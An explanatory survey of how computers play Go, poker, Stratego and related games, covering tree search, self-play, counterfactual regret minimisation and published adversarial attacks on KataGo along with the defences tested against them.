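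The bigger problem was evaluating the positions where the search stopped. Counting pieces gives a useful first estimate in chess, but all Go stones are alike, and a group of twenty may be worth nothing if the opponent can eventually capture it. Whether the opponent can do so may depend on a long fight or on a stone on the other side of the board. Nobody found a reliable formula for evaluating such positions.

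Go is hard to search even on tiny boards. On a 3 × 7 board, the program MIGOS finds a 5-point win for Black when it searches 23 moves deep, but it has to search 39 moves deep to find that Black can win the whole board.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, does not need a hand-written evaluation function. Early programs that used it judged a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and averaging the results. By 2009 they were challenging professionals on 9 × 9 boards. AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, combined the search with neural networks and beat two of the world's best players, Lee Sedol by 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie by 3–0 in 2017.

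Current programs, like Leela Chess Zero, use a network's move probabilities and its estimates of the chance of winning to build a tree one position at a time. In each cycle, called a visit, the program follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches one not yet in the tree. It adds this new position and uses the network's estimate for it to update the average for every position on the path back to the current position.

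To choose which move to follow, the program adds a bonus to each move's average result. In a simplified form, the bonus is P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves. Suppose the program has made 16 visits, split between two moves.

| Move | P | Visits | Average chance of winning | Bonus | Total |
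|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 13 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The next visit goes to B. If it leads to a position where the player has only a 5% chance of winning, B's average falls to 0.425. B's total is then 0.67 and A's is 0.71, so the following visit goes to A. After the last visit, the program normally plays the most-visited move.

This method concentrates on moves that look good, so it can play well despite the size of the tree. But unlike alpha-beta search, it may miss a winning reply because the network gave that reply a low probability.

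### Learning from self-play

KataGo's network learns from games the program plays against itself, as did AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that started from the rules alone. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the training cycle. The current network plays games, using tree search to choose its moves. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities better match the search's choices and its estimates of who will win better match the results. The new network plays the next batch of games, and it usually chooses better moves because its search starts from better guesses.

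By 2022 KataGo's training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. Without any search, the resulting network played about as well as a top-100 European player. With a search of 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than the best humans.

### An attacker that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat this version of KataGo. It started from a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position but did not use its weights directly. The attacker first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then versions with more search.

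The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the computer rules gave the attacker more points. The team blocked this trick and trained another attacker with about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training used. The new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

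The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring. More search helps somewhat, but the search uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions.

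The attacker otherwise plays so poorly that even amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he then used the method to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

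### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it became effective again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other defences.

One was to alternate the training over nine rounds, training KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo. The other was to change the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might cause the mistake. The team trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

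New ring attacks beat all three repairs. The table includes a result at higher search from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
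| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the percentages do not show which repair worked best. The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the arms-race program in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board* likewise describes KataGo's defences as incomplete but of some use.

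Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then cannot recapture because of superko. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although KataGo had trained under superko and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

### What the evidence from 2026 adds

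The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests do not show how well current versions would resist. In August 2026 Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could still beat the best programs by playing messy, apparently foolish moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. Sanyan Caijing's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported the remark, which fits the earlier results but was not a test.

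A month earlier, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had beaten KataGo 2–1 by more conventional means. According to Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The match shows that KataGo could not always overcome this handicap against the best human. We can infer little from it about an even game, because even a perfect player would lose from a bad enough starting position to an opponent who made no serious mistakes.

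### What self-play does not test

In self-play, the same network chooses the moves for both sides. If it wrongly judges a ring to be safe, neither side has a reason to attack one, so the training games contain few examples that could correct the mistake. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy no opponent can exploit. Real training, however, covers only a tiny part of the game, mostly positions that the program's own choices lead to.

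A weak solution has to cover every legal reply, including the strange moves of a player who would lose to an amateur. The proof for the 5 × 5 board covers all of them. On the full board, nobody can list every reply, and adding known attacks to a program's training games protects it mainly against those attacks.

Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. In their arms race, however, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Both teams also suggest trying methods from poker and Stratego, where players must avoid being predictable.

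## Two-player poker: solving a game with hidden cards

Poker players have to be unpredictable because their opponents cannot see their cards. Opponents soon learn to fold against a player who bets only with strong hands, and to call a player who bluffs too much. Perfect play therefore includes bluffing at the right frequency. In a game with three cards, a person can work out this frequency by hand. In 2015, a computer calculated an almost perfect strategy for one form of poker that people play for money.

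A position in poker includes both players' cards, so neither player knows exactly which position they are in. An information set consists of all the positions that a player cannot tell apart, given what they have seen, and must therefore treat alike. A poker strategy gives the probability of each legal move in every information set, so it is generally a mixed strategy.

### How often to bluff with three cards

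In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Harold Kuhn reduced poker to three cards, here a jack, a queen and a king. Two players, say Anna and Ben, each put one chip in the pot and take one card. Anna either passes or bets another chip. If she passes, Ben has the same choice. A player facing a bet either calls, by adding a chip, or folds and loses the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

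The game has 12 information sets. In one of them, Anna has the queen, she has passed, and Ben has bet. She cannot tell whether he has the jack or the king.

Some decisions are easy. Nobody should call with the jack or fold the king. A player with the queen gains nothing by making the first bet, because a jack will fold and a king will call. The harder decision is how often Ben should bluff with the jack after Anna passes.

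Suppose Anna has the queen. Ben is equally likely to have the jack or the king, and he always bets with the king. Let x be the probability that he bluffs by betting with the jack. If Anna folds, she loses one chip. If she calls, she wins two chips when Ben has the jack and loses two when he has the king, so her average result is (2x − 2)/(1 + x). This equals −1, the same as folding, when x = 1/3, which makes a quarter of the bets she faces with a queen bluffs. Anna should always call if Ben bluffs more often than that, and always fold if he bluffs less often.

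Similar calculations show that Ben should call with the queen a third of the time, and that Anna can play perfectly by always passing first and then calling with the queen a third of the time. The table gives her average result for each deal if both play this way.

| Anna | Ben | What happens | Anna's average result, in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both pass | −1 |
| Jack | King | Ben bets, Anna folds | −1 |
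| Queen | Jack | Ben bluffs 1/3 of the time, Anna calls 1/3 of his bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | Ben bets, Anna calls 1/3 of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | Ben bluffs 1/3 of the time, Anna calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | Both pass | +1 |

The six deals are equally likely, so Anna loses 1/18 of a chip per game on average. Kuhn suggested that her disadvantage comes from having to act first. He also found that if a bet is twice the size of the opening payment, neither player should bluff and the game is even.

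*Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives a general formula for a single bet. Suppose the pot is K times the bet, and the possible bluffer has the better hand with probability P. That player should bluff with probability P/(1 − P) × 1/(1 + K), and the opponent should call with probability K/(1 + K). When Ben bets in Kuhn's game, K is 2 and P is 1/2, so Ben should bluff a third of the time and Anna should call two thirds of the time. This matches the table, where Anna always calls with a king and calls with a queen a third of the time.

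### Why backward induction fails

Backward induction gives each position a value that does not depend on how the players reached it. This doesn't work when Anna holds a queen and must call or fold, even though hers is the last decision in the game. The value of calling depends on how often Ben bluffs with a jack, which he decided one move earlier. His best bluffing frequency depends on how often Anna will call, so neither decision can be calculated before the other.

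Anna's decision also depends on a part of the tree that the players never entered. Instead of always passing with the king, she can bet it with any probability g, as long as she also bets the jack with probability g/3 and calls with the queen with probability (1 + g)/3. If she never bets the king first, she should call with the queen a third of the time. If she always bets the king, she should call with the queen two thirds of the time, because her pass then rules out the king. This makes bluffing safer for Ben, so she has to call more often to discourage it.

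### The minimax theorem and a new meaning of "solved"

Anna and Ben's strategies form an equilibrium, which means that neither can gain by changing strategy if the other doesn't. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game in which one side wins what the other loses has such a pair of strategies. His minimax theorem gives each such game a single value, v. One player has a mixed strategy that wins at least v on average against any opponent, and the other has one that never gives up more than v on average. In Kuhn's game, v is −1/18 for Anna.

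The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the strategy, as long as the random choices stay secret. Ben could announce that he bluffs with a third of his jacks, and Anna still couldn't profit from knowing this.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. It is how much less than the game value the strategy earns against an opponent who knows it and replies perfectly. Suppose Ben never bluffs but otherwise plays as before. Anna's best reply is to fold every queen when he bets and bet her kings. She then wins 1/18 of a chip per game instead of losing 1/18, so Ben's exploitability is 1/9. If he always bluffs with the jack, she can win 1/6 of a chip per game by calling with every queen and checking her kings to let him bluff, so his exploitability is 2/9.

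*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) adapted Allis's grades of solution to games with hidden cards. A weak solution is an equilibrium strategy, which has an exploitability of zero. A strong solution has no clear meaning in these games, because a later position has no single value of its own. Large games can usually be solved only approximately, so in practice a solution is judged by how close its exploitability is to zero.

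### Learning from regret

Kuhn solved his game by listing complete plans, each specifying a move for every situation. Anna has 27 such plans and Ben has 64. This method quickly becomes infeasible for larger games. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, has only 288 information sets but more than 10^86 plans.

Counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, avoids listing plans by improving the choice in each information set separately. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced it in 2007. The regret for a move is the result it would have produced minus the result the player actually got. The program adds up the regrets over many rounds and chooses its next move with probabilities proportional to the positive totals. If R(a) is the total regret for move a, and R⁺(a) is the same number with negative values replaced by zero, the rule is

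probability of a = R⁺(a) / (sum of R⁺ over all legal moves).

If no total is positive, all moves are equally likely.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the totals build up. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The first two rounds below come from *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013), and the third continues their example. The numbers are in the order rock, paper, scissors.

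| Round | Probabilities | What happens | Regrets added | Total regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Our rock loses to paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | Our scissors lose to rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | Our paper loses to scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 |

In the first round, paper would have drawn instead of losing, a regret of 1, and scissors would have won, a regret of 2. After the third round the probabilities are equal again, which happens to be the equilibrium, but the next result will move them away from it. The average of the probabilities over all rounds does settle down. Neller and Lanctot note that people often mistake the final strategy for the solution.

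When both players use the rule, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Each player's regret per round shrinks towards zero, so playing any single move in every round would not have done much better on average against the opponent's moves. Neither player could therefore gain much by switching strategies against the opponent's average strategy.

In a game with several moves, CFR stores a total for each move in each information set. It multiplies each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to that set, assuming that the player always chooses the moves that lead there. Suppose Anna and Ben begin Kuhn's game by choosing every move with probability 1/2. Anna gets the queen a third of the time, and Ben bets half the time after a pass, so her decision whether to call with the queen has a weight of 1/6. Calling is worth 0 on average, because Ben is equally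 likely to have the jack or the king, and folding is worth −1. Choosing each with probability 1/2 is therefore worth −1/2. The weighted regret for calling is 1/6 × (0 + 1/2) = 1/12, and the weighted regret for folding is −1/12.

In the next round Anna will always call in this situation. If Ben then bluffs less, her regret for not folding will grow and she will call less often. The program doesn't need to settle either player's strategy first, because it adjusts both repeatedly.

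CFR can take many rounds. According to *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018), the best proven limit on the number of rounds standard CFR needs grows with the inverse square of the error, so an answer ten times as accurate could take a hundred times as many rounds. Some versions converge much faster in practice. The paper introduces variants that weight rounds unequally, and one of them outperformed the previous best method in every game tested.

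### Limit hold'em: almost solved

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards. Five public cards then appear in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. Heads-up limit hold'em is the two-player version with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. In 1997 the computer scientists Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve a full-scale poker game.

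Heads-up limit hold'em has 3.16 × 10^17 positions, fewer than checkers. They form 3.19 × 10^14 information sets where a player must act, or 1.38 × 10^13 after allowing for equivalent suits. Bowling and colleagues solved the game with CFR+, a version of CFR developed by team member Oskari Tammelin. In ordinary CFR, a move with a total regret of −100 has to make up all 100 points before the program tries it again. CFR+ never lets a move's total regret fall below zero, so the program can try the move again as soon as it proves useful.

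The program divided the game into 110,565 parts and ran on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. It went through the whole game 1,579 times in 68.5 days, using 900 core-years. Compression reduced the storage from 262 TB to 10.9 TB. Takizawa's proof for Othello took a similar amount of computing, about 1,300 core-years, although Othello has tens of billions of times as many positions. Alpha-beta search could skip nearly all of those positions, whereas CFR+ had to revisit every part of the poker game.

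The strategy's exploitability is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game. Each deal counts as a game, and the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start it. Always folding would lose 750 thousandths of a big blind per game.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because the remaining error is too small for a person to detect in a lifetime. They imagined a perfect opponent who plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million games. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. In one such lifetime out of twenty, luck could therefore offset an average loss of up to 1.64 × 5/√61,000,000, or about 1.05 thousandths of a big blind per game. The team set the limit for the error at one thousandth of a big blind per game.

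The result also proves that the dealer has an advantage, worth between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game. The dealer should almost always open by raising or folding, which supports the conventional advice. The strategy opens with a call only 0.06% of the time. As the non-dealer, it plays more hands than most people would.

Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Tuomas Sandholm later found a gap in the original proof that CFR+ converges. The program updates the two players' strategies in turn, but the proof relied on a theorem that does not apply to such updates. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) repaired the proof with the same error limit. The gap did not affect the poker result, because Bowling's team had calculated the finished strategy's exploitability directly.

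### No-limit hold'em: too large to list

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any whole number of chips, up to all they have. The standard two-player version used in research has more than 10^160 decision points, so no program can go through the whole game even once.

The usual approach was to solve a smaller version of the game instead. A program might treat a bet of $101 as $100, and group similar hands together. Brown and Sandholm pointed out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (January 2018) that rounding works less well for a bet of $150, which may need a different response from a bet of either $100 or $200. An opponent can look for bets that the program handles badly and exploit them.

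*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of three leading programs that had done well in competitions against each other. Each program faced an attacker that knew the program's probabilities but looked only a short way ahead, so the program's exploitability is at least as large as the attacker's winnings. The attacker won more than three big blinds per game from each program, over four times what a player would lose by always folding.

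### Searching with beliefs

DeepStack, a program by Moravčík and colleagues, looks a few moves ahead before each turn, much as a chess engine does. Evaluating the positions where the search stops is harder than in chess. A chess evaluation function can give a position a single number, but the value of a poker hand depends on which other hands the players might have.

DeepStack therefore works with ranges, which list a probability for each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. Players can update a range after each move. In Kuhn's game, if Anna has the queen, she at first thinks Ben is equally likely to have the jack or the king. If he bets after her pass, and she knows that he bluffs with a third of his jacks, the probability that he has the king rises to 3/4. DeepStack's neural network takes both players' ranges, the public cards and the size of the pot, and estimates the value of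 every possible hand. The team trained it on 11 million random poker situations that they had solved approximately.

The network's estimates replace the distant part of the tree, and CFR solves the nearer part. The ranges change in every iteration of CFR, so the program has to query the network again each time.

DeepStack can calculate its own range because it knows its own strategy, but it cannot be sure of the opponent's range. So it records how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand, and looks for a strategy that does not let any hand win more than that. An opponent then cannot profit by playing differently from what the program expected. Moravčík and colleagues proved that this method comes as close to equilibrium as desired if the network is accurate enough and CFR runs for long enough. The proof does not fully cover the program that played, which considered only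 a few bet sizes so that it could move within five seconds.

In late 2016 DeepStack played 44,852 games against 33 professionals and won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per game. Professionals consider 50 a good margin. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 games requested of each, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The attacker that had beaten the older programs lost heavily to DeepStack. That result is encouraging, but the test may have missed a weakness, and nobody can calculate DeepStack's exact exploitability.

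Brown and Sandholm objected that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in two-player no-limit poker, and that nobody had shown that DeepStack could beat the best earlier programs. Their program, Libratus, played four specialists in January 2017. It started with a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. From the third betting round, or earlier if little of the game remained, it solved the rest of the game again in more detail.

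Solving a later part separately is risky, as the example of Anna's queen illustrates. If the program assumes the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, it may get the opponent's range wrong. Libratus guards against this by adding an imaginary choice at the start of the new calculation. For each possible hand, the opponent can either play on or take the amount the blueprint predicts that hand would win. The new strategy therefore has to work against every hand, not only the likely ones. Brown and Sandholm call this "safe" solving and tested it in smaller games where they could calculate exploitability exactly.

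| Exploitability, in thousandths of a big blind per game | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Later part solved without the safeguard | 5.51 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Later part solved with the safeguard | 22.6 | 9.84 | 72.6 |

Without the safeguard, the strategy was best in one game, but in another the extra calculation made it almost ten times as exploitable as the blueprint.

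Libratus also calculated a new answer when an opponent made an unexpected bet late in a game. It usually rounded early bets to a size in the blueprint. Each night it calculated proper answers to sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint. Libratus won the match by 147 thousandths of a big blind per game over 120,000 games, and beat all four professionals individually. The specialists spent twenty days looking for weaknesses, which is a demanding test, but it doesn't rule out a weakness like the one in KataGo, which also looked unbeatable until a program was trained specifically to attack it.

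Another way to stop a search early is to let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) found that exploitability falls as the opponent gets more strategies to choose from. In one test, solving to the end of the game would have produced a slightly better strategy but required a calculation about 10,000 times as large.

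### Six players: equilibrium without a guarantee

With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy can lose. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and if one player differs from the other two, that player pays each of them a chip. Everyone choosing heads is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched alone would lose two chips. Everyone choosing tails is an equilibrium for the same reason. But a player who follows the heads equilibrium loses two chips every round if the other two follow the tails equilibrium. Even a player who chooses at random loses one chip per round on average if the other two always match each other.

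The minimax theorem does not apply to three-player poker, so the game may have no single value. Nash and Shapley found in *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game* that their game had a clear value when the opening payment was no larger than the bet, or more than four times as large, but had none in at least two cases in between.

Brown and Sandholm nevertheless used similar methods for six-player no-limit hold'em in their 2019 program Pluribus, described in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Pluribus came out ahead over 10,000 games against 13 professionals, who played five at a time. In another test, two professionals each played 5,000 games against five copies of Pluribus, and both lost. Computing its blueprint took eight days and 12,400 core-hours, according to Technology Networks' *"Superhuman" AI Plays Five Pros Off the Poker Table*. That is about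 1.4 core-years, compared with 900 for the near-perfect solution of limit hold'em. Using so little computation is impressive, but a winning record is the only evidence that Pluribus plays well. No theorem limits how much it could lose to a different group of opponents.

### Poker in 2025 and 2026

Programs for no-limit hold'em still compute approximate equilibria in simplified versions of the game, according to *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025), but they have become much faster and easier to use. *More Powerful Than Ever* (Pitt, 2026) describes a new feature of GTO Wizard, a commercial training tool, that analyses the first betting round of tournament games with up to nine players. It runs in seconds and works on a phone, whereas users used to wait about half an hour after changing the set-up of such an analysis. With nine players, though, even an exact equilibrium would not guarantee that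 a player avoids losing.

Some researchers now want programs to win more from weak opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) points out that an equilibrium strategy is safe but passes up extra winnings when others make mistakes. Trying to take those winnings is risky, as Kuhn's game shows. If Ben never bluffs, Anna can win 1/18 of a chip per game by betting every king and folding every queen when he bets. If Ben notices, he can bet whenever she passes and fold whenever she bets, and she will lose 1/3 of a chip per game. Pluribus avoided this risk by never adapting its strategy to its opponents.

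*PokaiTrainer* (2026) applies CFR to another game with hidden information, competitive Pokémon battles. Before each turn, the program solves a simplified game with payoffs between −1 and 1. In that simplified game, an opponent who knew its strategy could gain only 0.0004 on average. The program could lose more in a real battle, because the simplification leaves out some moves and the network that evaluates later positions can make errors. In the paper's tests, a program that does not search for an equilibrium did about equally well against a fixed set of opponents, but an attacker designed to exploit it could beat it whichever method it used to choose among its moves.

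## Stratego and StarCraft II: more hidden information than can be listed

A poker program can keep a probability for every hand its opponent might hold. In Texas hold'em there are 1,225 such hands, because the opponent's two cards come from the 50 that the program does not hold. In the board game Stratego, the opponent's pieces can start in about 10^33 arrangements, and no computer can store a list that long. A program has nevertheless beaten the most successful Stratego player in history, by drawing likely arrangements at random instead of listing them all. The video game StarCraft II adds another difficulty, because both players act at the same time.

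### Forty hidden pieces

Stratego players sit at opposite ends of a 10 × 10 board with two lakes that no piece can enter. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four nearest rows, and then they take turns moving one piece. Most pieces move one square, but scouts can move any distance in a straight line. A piece attacks by moving onto an enemy piece. Both players reveal the two pieces, and the lower-ranked one leaves the board, or both do if their ranks are equal. Bombs and the flag never move, and only a miner can remove a bomb. The spy is weak but defeats the marshal, the highest-ranked piece, if the spy is the one attacking. Capturing the enemy flag wins the game.

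If all 40 pieces were different, a player could arrange them in 40! ways. A set includes eight scouts, six bombs, five miners, three kinds of piece that come in fours, three majors and two colonels, and swapping identical pieces changes nothing. The number of different arrangements is therefore

40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4!³ × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives 10^66 possible starting setups for each player, but that is roughly the number for both players together. It puts the game tree at about 10^535 states, compared with 10^360 for Go and 10^164 for no-limit hold'em. Stratego games often last hundreds of moves.

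Stratego has about 10^115 positions, according to a copy of Wikipedia at iiab.live, fewer than Go's 10^170. The methods that worked in Go and poker did not work in Stratego because of its hidden pieces.

### Why a list of beliefs is impossible

A Stratego program that stored a probability for every possibility, as DeepStack does, would need lists with 1.4 × 10^33 entries. At one byte per entry, a single list would take almost 10^20 times as much space as the seven-piece chess tablebases.

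Considering only the most likely arrangement would not solve the problem. Suppose an unknown piece chases your colonel. Whether you should run away depends on how often your opponent would chase it with a marshal and how often with a scout, as a bluff. Whether they should bluff with the scout depends in turn on what they would do with the marshal. A program therefore has to balance its decisions across many arrangements that look the same to the other player.

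The number of possible arrangements shrinks during a game. Suppose your opponent has ten unrevealed pieces left: three bombs, the flag, two miners, two scouts, the spy and the marshal. These can be arranged in 10! / (3! × 2! × 2!) = 151,200 ways. Bombs and the flag cannot move, so if six of the ten pieces have moved, those six must be the miners, scouts, spy and marshal. They can be in 180 orders, and the flag can be any of the other four pieces, which leaves 180 × 4 = 720 arrangements. That is fewer than the number of two-card hands in hold'em, but by then one player may have been winning for a long time.

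### DeepNash: learning towards equilibrium without search

Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind avoided the problem by not listing beliefs. Their program, DeepNash, used a neural network that took in the visible board, its own pieces and the recent moves, and returned a probability for each possible move. It learned both how to arrange its pieces at the start and how to move them by playing against itself.

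In games with hidden information, ordinary self-play can cycle through strategies without settling. In matching pennies, Anna and Ben each choose heads or tails, and Anna wins if the coins match. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. But if Ben favours heads, Anna learns to choose heads, Ben switches to tails, Anna follows, and so on. CFR avoids this problem by averaging each player's strategy over all rounds, but averages are hard to store accurately when a neural network represents the strategy.

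DeepNash instead used regularised Nash dynamics, a method that changes the rewards. It starts with an arbitrary reference strategy. If the reference chooses a move with probability r and the player chooses it with probability p, the method subtracts η × log(p/r) from the player's reward, where η sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent receives the same amount, so one player's gain is still the other's loss. With this penalty, the players' strategies converge instead of cycling. They are not yet an equilibrium of the original game, so the method uses them as the next reference and repeats the process.

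The table shows this for matching pennies with η = 0.2. The first round is an example from Perolat and colleagues, and the later rounds use the same formula.

| Round | Anna chooses heads | Ben chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |

DeepNash's network still gave small probabilities to obvious blunders in Stratego. A player with a 0.1% chance of blundering on each turn has a 63% chance of blundering at least once in 1,000 turns, so an opponent could simply wait for a mistake. DeepNash therefore dropped moves with a probability below 3%. It also looked two moves ahead to rule out some clear mistakes, and this check affected fewer than 1.5% of its turns against people.

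DeepNash learned to bluff and to protect hidden information. In one game it chased an opponent's colonel with a scout, as if the scout were the marshal. The opponent brought up the spy to capture the supposed marshal and lost the spy. In another game, DeepNash could have taken a captain with its general but gave that move zero probability, probably because the attack would have revealed the general.

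### How good was DeepNash?

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a Stratego website, and reached third place in the site's annual and all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier programs. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* that the game had "now been mastered".

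That was premature. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that most strong players had already left Gravon, whose final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents did not know that they were playing a program, or that its strategy was fixed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to attack repeatedly. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and the losses included most of its games against the highest-ranked players it faced.

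Sokota's team had built a rival program, so it had an interest in the comparison, but the championship results support its criticism. The team asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

### Ataraxos: searching with samples

The rival program, Ataraxos, reintroduced search. The team first described it in November 2025, when the paper was still called *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*.

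One of its networks chooses the starting arrangement, and another chooses moves and estimates who will win. Both learn from self-play. Early in training, a strong penalty keeps their choices random while the program makes large changes to its strategy. Later, both the penalty and these changes get smaller. When the team reduced the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but then its play became too predictable and it stopped learning.

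A third network, the belief network, learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. It trains on self-play records, which show what those pieces actually were. The network predicts the pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so it can produce a complete, plausible arrangement in at most 40 steps without calculating a probability for every possible arrangement.

Before each move, Ataraxos samples a set of these arrangements. It tries each candidate move against them, uses the move network to continue play for both sides, and averages the network's estimates of the positions reached. In its match against a human champion, it ran 1,000 such playouts, each 40 moves long, in about 1.26 seconds on one graphics processor.

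Always choosing the move with the best average would make the program predictable, so the search only adjusts the move network's probabilities, as one more step of training would. Apart from a smaller second term, it multiplies each move's probability by e^(v/c) and rescales the results to add up to 100%, where v is the move's estimated value and c controls how far the search can depart from the network. Suppose the network chooses move A 70% of the time and move B 30%, and the playouts rate B higher by 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. With c = 0.02, B's probability rises to 54%. With a much smaller c, the program would play B almost every time.

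The team measured how much each part of the search contributed.

| Version of Ataraxos | Rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search, with c = 0.02 | 2,218 |
| Search with beliefs that assume the opponent plays at random | 2,148 |
| Search with nothing tying it to the move network | 1,733 |

The last version was much weaker than the network alone. Its playouts used the same network for both players, so the search exploited that network's quirks, which other opponents did not share. The belief network has a similar limitation because it learns from games in which the opponent plays like Ataraxos. The team randomly switched off parts of the belief network during training to help it handle unfamiliar styles of play.

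### Fifteen wins, one loss and four draws

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Ataraxos won 15, lost one and drew four. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would have had about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games.

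The games were not really independent, because Niemeijer could study earlier ones. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a $1,000 fee. These conditions make the match a better test than DeepNash's anonymous games. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 World Championship.

Players found its pieces hard to identify from the way they moved. It often put its flag in a back corner, which people consider difficult to defend. When it was losing, it stalled so persistently that some thought it rude.

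Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, based partly on one of its developers' memory of how long the training run took. Ataraxos also learned from fewer games, about 160 million compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion.

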